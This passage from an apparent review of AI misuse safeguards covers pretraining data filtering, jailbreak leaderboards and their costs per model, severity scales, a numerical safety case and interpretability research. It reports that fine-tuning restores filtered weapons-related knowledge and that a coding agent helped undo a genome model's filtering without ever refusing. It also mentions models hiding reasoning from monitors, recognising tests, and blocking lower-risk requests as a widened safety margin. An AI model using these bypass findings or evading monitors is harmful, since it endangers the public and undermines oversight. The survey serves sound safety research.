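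To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology. A model that doesn't know the subject can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore kept 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

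The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they warn that the filters also removed plenty of harmless text, which might affect the models in ways that standard tests miss.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

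In absolute terms, this is a small amount of training, about one token for every 1,800 in the original run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats the 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the lost knowledge, and estimates the computing cost at less than $100.

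That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make even though they contain only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. This protection varies by subject, because some dangerous material is much easier to find than the rest.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models those questions with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

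O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right document to give a model can also read it, so the model may add little. This is reasonable for a single abstract, but less convincing when an AI agent can search for hundreds of papers and combine them, which a novice might not be able to do.

They also tried to do more than keep models ignorant, by training them on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores.

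### Results from other filters

In an Anthropic experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that this cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by about a third, without reducing its useful abilities. O'Brien and colleagues saw a much larger effect. Casper and colleagues also cite research in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They think the details of the filter may matter a great deal, but say developers publish too little about what their filters remove for a precise comparison.

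One such detail is how much text to remove at a time. An otherwise harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, so a developer who removes whole documents must either lose useful text or let some dangerous text through. Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens instead. In their most effective version, they replaced the unwanted tokens with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict them.

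The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering out whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, but not of other subjects.

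A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, and did not noticeably refuse more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think it was enough for the model to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, and refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

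### Filtering in protein models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, which developers typically release with open weights. Some developers have cited filtering to justify open release, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). One type of biological model, the protein language model, treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. Scientists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

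Maiwald and colleagues, a team from AISI and other institutions, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They left viral proteins out of some training sets, and in the strictest version also left out other proteins closely resembling them.

Removing viral proteins from the training data mainly affected predictions about viruses. From the smallest model size to the largest, accuracy in predicting the effects of viral mutations rose only 36% as much for filtered models as for unfiltered ones. For mutations in other proteins, it rose 99% as much. However, most of the loss in the largest models came from a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the effect on many other families.

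Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive kind of recovery took the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. Recovery for the next largest model, with 650 million parameters, cost about $15. AISI describes the safeguard as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

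This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 1.3 billion tokens, more than four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. The relevant protein data is also mostly public, so an attacker would have less trouble finding it. Undoing the filtering took more effort for bigger models, which gives some hope that filtering could become a serious obstacle at much larger sizes. But Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training. Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement, since Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount at every model size, while Rathi and Radford used more for larger models.

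These experiments measure how well a model predicts biological data, and nobody yet has a reliable way to convert such scores into a risk of harm. The same limitation applies to an earlier study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), which improved some potentially dangerous abilities of a filtered genome model by fine-tuning it on the kind of data that had been filtered out.

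Lack of technical skill is also becoming less of a barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a test in which someone with no biology expertise used an AI coding agent to undo the filtering safeguard of an open genome model. The work took one weekend, and the agent never refused to help. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

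### Knowledge with good uses, and knowledge worked out again

To remove an ability, a developer has to separate it from the abilities worth keeping. Defending a computer network requires much of the same knowledge as breaking into it, and Casper and colleagues regard filtering in such cases as an open question. Roland and colleagues say that where a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

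Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. It has worked best on broad areas of science, and less well on toxic language, the tendency to comply with harmful requests and some narrow scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. A model can be abusive without any specialised facts, so filtering does less to prevent abuse. Other researchers have found that some exposure to toxic text can even make it easier to train a model not to produce it.

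A company that keeps its weights private can limit this knowledge to people it trusts. It could switch on GRAM's virology module only for approved laboratories, or give a filtered model access to a restricted database when those laboratories use it. An open-weight developer has to either delete the module before release, which also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers, or make it available to everyone.

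A filter that catches 99% of a million relevant documents still leaves 10,000 in the training set, and language models can learn from surprisingly little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred facts that no single training document stated, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that had passed a filter.

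In a small example from the protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model before fine-tuning, or 33% on a separate set of tests. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the filtered one remained behind.

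It is therefore uncertain how well filtering would work on much larger models. In all three studies that varied model size, filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models, but the largest had only 5 billion parameters. A far more capable model might lose even more ability relative to an unfiltered version, but still be better than smaller models at working out what its developers left out of its training data.

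## How strong today's safeguards are and how that strength is argued

Nobody can yet reliably remove dangerous abilities from large models, so developers mostly try to make those abilities hard to reach. Testers have begun to measure how much time, money and skill it takes to get past a safeguard.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's testers pose as attackers and record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

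However, the time needed to bypass safeguards differed greatly between two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. On the later one, the same goal took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well.

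This comparison covers only two models and the subject that developers defend most heavily. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did, though a novice could also copy someone else's jailbreak.

Other subjects have improved less. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gave typical figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason for the gap is that developers build some filters for a single subject. Another is that few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, so developers can block such requests without annoying many users. Harmful requests about computer security are harder to tell apart from innocent ones.

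Differences in the strength of developers' safeguards mostly reflect how much work each developer has put into them. AISI found that some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks.

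### The same attacks on four companies' models

AISI does not name the models in these comparisons, but FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, names the models it tests. In July 2026 it ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes the results.

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 on each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

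The test had three rounds. To advance, an attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests on a subject, then on at least half of 24 others. In the last round, it counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
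| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Of the red-teamer's attacks, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. For cyber threats alone, finding one at random cost $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This price is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

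The test conditions did not favour Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood the jailbreak attempts. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and the researchers first screened these two at a medium reasoning setting but ran Grok and Gemini at their highest setting throughout.

Newer versions of a model did not always have better safeguards. Grok 4.5 resisted all the expert-designed attacks in biology, including 10 that had been universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. On the other subjects, it did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse.

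The failures are more conclusive than the passes. By the rule of three, a model that resisted all 1,000 random attacks could still have a true attack success rate of up to 0.3%. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 of them could still work on such a model. The automatic grader also missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified, though it rarely marked an unsuccessful answer as successful.

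More importantly, because of the expense, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be the most effective kind against well-defended models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. One of the article's writers worked on research matching the leaderboard's.

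Even so, the leaderboard is good evidence that engineering can make a large difference. The models that resisted attack came from companies that had spent more than a year improving layered defences, and Timm and colleagues say other developers could use publicly described methods to fix the weaknesses the team found. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse.

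### Results from late 2026

Newer models have since replaced those on the July leaderboard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, someone with a 2.9% chance of success per attempt would need 24 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that some models have no easily found universal jailbreak, because each success here yields only one harmful answer.

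Gray Swan also held a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at least once, so skill seems to matter a great deal. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Strong test results for a complete system can hide a weak safeguard within it. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI's biological classifiers were switched off. Every version refused these requests when all the safeguards were on, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed the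 weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request without the classifiers.

Results can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so the organisation now regularly repeats its test of 542 biology prompts. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Some of those prompts are close to harmful, but a model that answers so few of them is of limited use to biologists. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index and measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

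### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A count of jailbreaks gives equal weight to a trick that reveals textbook chemistry and one that helps an expert attack a power station. This became a practical problem in mid-2026, when the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. AI Frontiers attributes the decision to an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cyber tasks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that when the model returned, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard that focuses on a jailbreak's outcomes and impact.

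In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates them by the abilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

A draft that Anthropic published in mid-2026 shows in more detail how such a scale can work. It covers cyber jailbreaks and has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

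- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 whatever the other scores.

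Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find this flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate 0, because any security scanner can find the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing from the same model behaviour.

Adding the scores lets a jailbreak that is easy to find but gives little help score as high as a well-hidden one that gives a lot. Reviewers can only raise ratings, so they cannot correct one that is too high. A severity scale covers only reported jailbreaks, so it can help a company decide what to repair first but cannot show how many remain.

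### A safety case with numbers

A developer can write a safety case to connect such measurements to actual harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do this for an AI assistant. The developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a model to estimate how much misuse that effort would prevent.

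The version below simplifies their approach, and all of its numbers are invented.

1. **Threat actors.** The developer decides whose misuse to consider. Suppose 100 people a year, none of them experts, would seriously try to use the assistant to make a weapon.
2. **Effort to get past the safeguards.** Suppose such a person would need 50 hours, including 20 hours spent replacing banned accounts. Suppose also that people persist for 10 hours on average and are equally likely to give up in any hour. The share who last long enough is then e^(−50/10), or about 0.67%.
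3. **Help gained.** With the assistant's help, a person's chance of making the weapon rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points.
4. **Expected harm.** If each success would kill 1,000 people, the assistant adds

   100 × 0.0067 × 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.67 expected deaths a year

Without safeguards, everyone would get the help, and the figure would be 100. Suppose the developer sets a limit of 2. After deployment, the developer keeps testing and watches for new jailbreaks. If the estimate rises above the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access to the assistant.

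The estimate is below the limit, so the case succeeds on these numbers. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Change | Share who get past | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| Twice as many people try | 0.67% | 1.3 |
| The assistant gives twice as much help | 0.67% | 1.3 |
| No account bans, so 30 hours are enough | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| People persist for 20 hours on average | 8.2% | 8.2 |

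Doubling the number of attackers doubles the expected harm, but doubling their persistence multiplies it by 12. The conclusion therefore depends most on how long attackers persist compared with the effort an attack requires. Red-teaming can help developers estimate that effort, though they still have to convert an expert's hours into a novice's. Red-teaming reveals little about how long real attackers would keep trying.

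The assumption that people are equally likely to give up in any hour also makes the case look stronger. If five of the 100 people would never give up, they alone would account for five expected deaths a year, and requiring more hours of effort would not reduce that number.

The fifth step matters just as much. If someone publishes a jailbreak that reduces the effort to one hour, about 90% of the people who try will get past the safeguards. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the developer stays below its limit only if such jailbreaks are usable for no more than about five days a year in total. If one stays usable for 30 days, the expected toll rises to about 8.

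### A failed safeguard and a resulting harm

If the help gained in the third step were zero, expected harm would not rise even if every safeguard failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested how much models help in practice, with 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Of the novices who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

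A novice may therefore be unable to do the work even with a detailed answer from a jailbreak. But these percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out that the models doubled the success rate. The models are also more than a year old.

Other evidence suggests that models help with parts of the process. AISI found that novices who used AI models, with or without ordinary internet searches, had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus compared with novices who used internet searches alone. Writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out, so this result is compatible with the trial's. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the same gap between what biosecurity tests measure and the risk of actual harm.

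### Whether raising the cost is enough

Some people argue that safeguards don't have to stop everyone. AISI doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse, but thinks strong defences on the most capable models can delay it. Defenders can use this delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", to repair software, prepare laws or develop medical countermeasures before the same capabilities become cheap and widely available. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative is also hopeful that risks can stay under control if safeguards and governance keep pace with the technology.

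On this view, banning accounts and fixing jailbreaks quickly matter as much as the filters. A person who loses an account after every few suspicious requests must spend time or money on new ones, and may have to find another jailbreak when the company fixes the one they were using. Bans work less well when new accounts are easy to open.

Restricting access to trusted users helps when a filter cannot judge the purpose of a request. For example, a security professional and a criminal may both ask for a program that exploits a software flaw. Anthropic intends Claude Fable 5 to block such high-risk requests until the company has better ways of limiting them to trusted users. The model also blocks many lower-risk requests as a "safety margin", which Anthropic made wider than for earlier models. SecureBio's biology test similarly separates topics that should be open to everyone, topics for verified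 researchers and a small set that should be restricted. Restricted access lets a company refuse fewer legitimate requests, but the company then has to verify its users and protect their accounts from theft.

Others argue that even a small failure rate is unacceptable when a single failure could be catastrophic. In the invented safety case, the assistant raises the yearly chance that someone makes the weapon by about 1 in 1,500. If the weapon would kill 10 million people instead of 1,000, the same safeguards would leave about 6,700 expected deaths a year. The developer also could not rely on fixing jailbreaks quickly, because a fix would not undo an attack.

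*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5's defences would have done little to stop someone who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58. Developers that judge risk by how much their own model adds to what attackers can already do could cite such alternatives to defend weaker safeguards. But if every company reasons this way, none has a reason to strengthen its safeguards first.

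The argument that safeguards help by making misuse slower and harder is strongest for limited harms that defenders can reduce in the time they gain, as with many software flaws. It is weaker for a weapon that could kill millions, because a few skilled and very persistent people may account for most of the risk. They might need less help from a model, so the model would add less to the risk, but they are also the least likely to give up after a ban or a week of failed attempts. Average break rates and hours of red-teaming don't measure how many such people there are.

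## Research that could make behaviour controllable and predictable

Developers currently find out how strong a safeguard is mainly by having people attack it. Researchers are trying to reduce this dependence by predicting how training data will affect a model, calculating how often a finished model will fail, or changing the mechanism that produces its answers. Most of their results so far come from small models.

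### Tracing behaviour back to training data

If developers knew which documents taught a model about a poison, they could remove those documents from the training data and keep the rest of the model's knowledge of chemistry. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that data filtering depends on knowing which data to remove, but researchers have not solved the problem of attributing each ability to particular data. If a filter misses too much, the developer has to repeat an expensive training run.

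The direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it, which is hopeless for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead. Suppose training had put slightly more emphasis on one example. For each unit of extra emphasis, a quantity f, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, would change by about

influence = −(gradient of f) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the model's error on the example)

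A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's weights increases, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights. In a toy model with one weight, increasing that weight might raise f at a rate of 3 and lower the error on the example at a rate of 2. If H is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. This is positive, so the example has made the harmful answer more likely.

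For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the smaller models, the passages that most influenced an answer tended to share its wording, while in the larger ones they were more often about related ideas. No handful of passages accounted for most of the influence, which suggests that deleting a few documents may not remove an ability. The formula also estimates the effect of slightly changing how much a passage counts in training, and may not accurately predict the effect of deleting thousands of documents at once.

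Developers can also test a change to training data on small models first. A study by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, listed in the survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), found that such changes generally affect small and large language models in similar ways. To show that either approach works for safeguards, a developer would have to predict how much removing certain documents would reduce a large model's harmful answers, including its answers to jailbreaks, then retrain the model without those documents and confirm the prediction.

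### Forecasting a change of character

Persona vectors already allow forecasts of this kind, but only for traits that somebody has named. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025, using a method much like the one Arditi had used to find a refusal direction.

1. Prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. The difference between its average activations in the two cases is the persona vector.
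2. Take a proposed training set. For each question in it, measure how much further the training answer lies along the vector than the answer the model would have given anyway.
3. Average these differences. A large positive average is a warning that training will strengthen the trait.

The researchers tested this on sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to invent facts, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on a range of datasets and measured how far each model's activations had moved along each vector. The correlation between this movement and the strength of the trait ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, which means it accounted for 58% to 94% of the variation in trait strength between datasets. Those figures use activations recorded after training, but the averages from step 3, which need only the data and the original model, were also good predictors. They also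 identified some examples that a text filter had missed.

The vectors can also help prevent the change. The team added the unwanted vector to the model's activations during training, so that the weights needed to shift less in that direction, and removed it afterwards. The resulting model showed the trait less strongly.

A developer can't compute a vector for a trait that nobody has thought of. An average over a whole dataset may also hide a narrow effect, such as the one in Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe experiment. A forecast that had warned of that effect before anyone tested the trained model would be much stronger evidence than a correlation for a trait chosen in advance.

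### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A sample of 100,000 inputs has only about a 0.01% chance of including an event that happens once in a billion inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, asked whether a model's internals could be used to estimate the probability of events too rare to be likely to appear in a sample. They studied the simplest version of the problem they could, which is to estimate how often a small model will rank one particular token first when its inputs are drawn from a defined random source.

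If a model's average failure rate over random inputs is low enough, even someone who chooses their inputs cannot find one that makes the model fail every time. Such an input would raise the average to at least the probability of drawing that input at random. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so that each string has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An average failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would then mean that no string of that length makes the model fail every time. Sampling could not establish a rate that low, but an analysis of the model's weights might.

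Analysing a model's weights could also reveal failures that testing prompts would miss. For example, a model might misbehave only when a scrambling function turns the prompt into a number ending in 12 particular digits. Finding such a prompt would take about a trillion tries, but anyone who could identify the rule in the weights would immediately know that the failure rate is one in a trillion.

Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target token and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input a million times more common than it naturally is, that input counts a millionth as much. The second splits each activation into the part that pushes towards the target token and everything else, then recombines the parts from different inputs. A thousand real activations give a million combinations, some of which may produce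 the token even though none of the originals did.

On eight kinds of text, including English and Spanish, both approaches did better than giving every token the same estimate. In one set of results, where lower scores are better, the two search methods averaged 2.2 and 3.3, the best recombination method averaged 3.8, and the constant estimate averaged 6.5.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with the scoring. One of the measures that Wu and Hilton used was

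loss = log(estimate / truth) + truth / estimate − 1

The scoring formula gives a penalty of 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low, which is sensible because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and the search methods often return zero for the rarest tokens because they never find an input that produces them. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. Parulekar and Liu changed the formula so that the penalty for zero is large but finite, and users can choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

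They also built a new estimator, which breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activations like those that ordinary text produces and keeps the ones closest to producing the target token. It copies these survivors and adjusts the copies slightly until they vary again, while keeping them plausible. After several rounds, it multiplies the fractions that survived each round to estimate the probability of the rare event. For example, if a tenth survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion.

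When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this estimator did better than recombination in models with one and four layers and about as well in a model with two. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Recombination treats the two parts of an activation as independent, which they often aren't. Overestimating is the safer error in a safety case, but a method that always overestimated could not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. A weakness of the new estimator is that it relies on a fitted approximation of normal activations.

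ARC has since concentrated on the more basic goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. In early 2026 it published a collection of networks that nobody had fully explained, even though they had fewer than 1,500 parameters, which suggests how far this research is from explaining a commercial model. Progress towards useful safeguards would mean estimating how likely a model is to produce a whole harmful answer, not just one token, and checking the estimate against a very large sample. The model would also have to be large enough to give such an answer.

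*Returning to ARC*, an essay by a researcher rejoining the centre, gives a reason to pursue this work even though it is far from practical use. Lines of research on how training generalises could all fail together, for example if very capable models learn to behave well merely to get through training. The researcher guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That concern is about models with aims of their own, but reliable estimates of how often a model produces rare outputs would be just as useful against misuse.

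### Reading and editing the mechanism

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They originally aimed to take a network apart into components that people could understand, as an engineer understands a pocket calculator, and so know what it would do with inputs nobody had tried. Two leading teams have now moved away from that plan. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the head of Google DeepMind's team, explains why the team now prefers problems where it can check its progress on current models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

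The time this analysis takes is part of the explanation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an older account of Anthropic's work, reported that understanding the mechanism behind a single answer took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. A modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

Less complete methods are already useful. One identifies concepts that a model is using but has not written down. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may represent "Texas" before it answers "Austin". Anthropic's Jacobian lens is used to find such intermediate steps by calculating how small changes in a layer's activations would affect what comes later, then averaging over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add mostly noise to this average.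 Their modified version sorts the activations into clusters and learns which clusters to ignore. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat the result as informal and preliminary.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

new activations = old activations + c × vector

where c sets the strength. Anthropic used it on a Claude Sonnet model to change how far the model recognised that it was in a test. Nanda cites this work because simple steering proved more effective there than more complex methods. It is also a partial answer to evaluation awareness, since testers can suppress the recognition and see whether behaviour gets worse. But they can't be sure that a steered model behaves exactly as an unsteered one would in real use.

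To edit a model dependably, researchers also need to predict what an edit will do. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report preliminary evidence that an internal feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether strengthening that feature will change the model's behaviour.

One reason Lindsey gives for the shift at Anthropic is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement, but it agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained Claude on scenarios resembling a test. Lindsey wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will affect alignment, as persona vectors attempt to do.

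Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could make up for some of this loss. The probes in Anthropic's misuse filters already read activations for one narrow purpose, and red-teamers have tested them for more than a thousand hours. Few other interpretability tools have been tested against people trying to fool them. A hard test would check whether a tool can recognise harmful help in disguises its builders had never seen, even after attackers have had time to adapt to it.

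### Teaching safety during pretraining

If safety training is easy to undo because it comes last and uses little data, developers could start it earlier. Li and colleagues made the most developed attempt so far by adding regular safety checks to pretraining text. Their experiments also show why harmless data alone may not be enough.

In the study's invented medical world, training text can state that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. The forbidden text starts with a wish to cause heart failure and names a drug that would do it. A model trained with all the forbidden text removed still learned to reverse the permitted facts. After further training on harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to 43.2% of the test requests, compared with 2.2% for the model that had learned to make checks. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome nearly eliminated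 the harmful answers, but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

In their larger experiment, on real web text, Li and colleagues also trained a model to make the same checks only in post-training. It recognised 80% of unsafe answers, while the model trained to make them since pretraining recognised 91%. The second model's "unsafe" verdicts were wrong slightly more often (5% compared with 2%). When the researchers fine-tuned both on harmful examples, the first model quickly stopped checking, while the second continued for longer. The advantage held for models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

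Labelling the data takes fairly little computing compared with training. A 0.6-billion-parameter classifier labelled 100 billion tokens for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and reading takes two, so labelling added about 12% to the computing needed for training. For a model a hundred times larger, the same classifier would add about 0.1%. Repeating pretraining still takes more computing than labelling, and a developer would also have to repeat it to change what counts as unsafe throughout the data. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need the checks only in a later part of pretraining.

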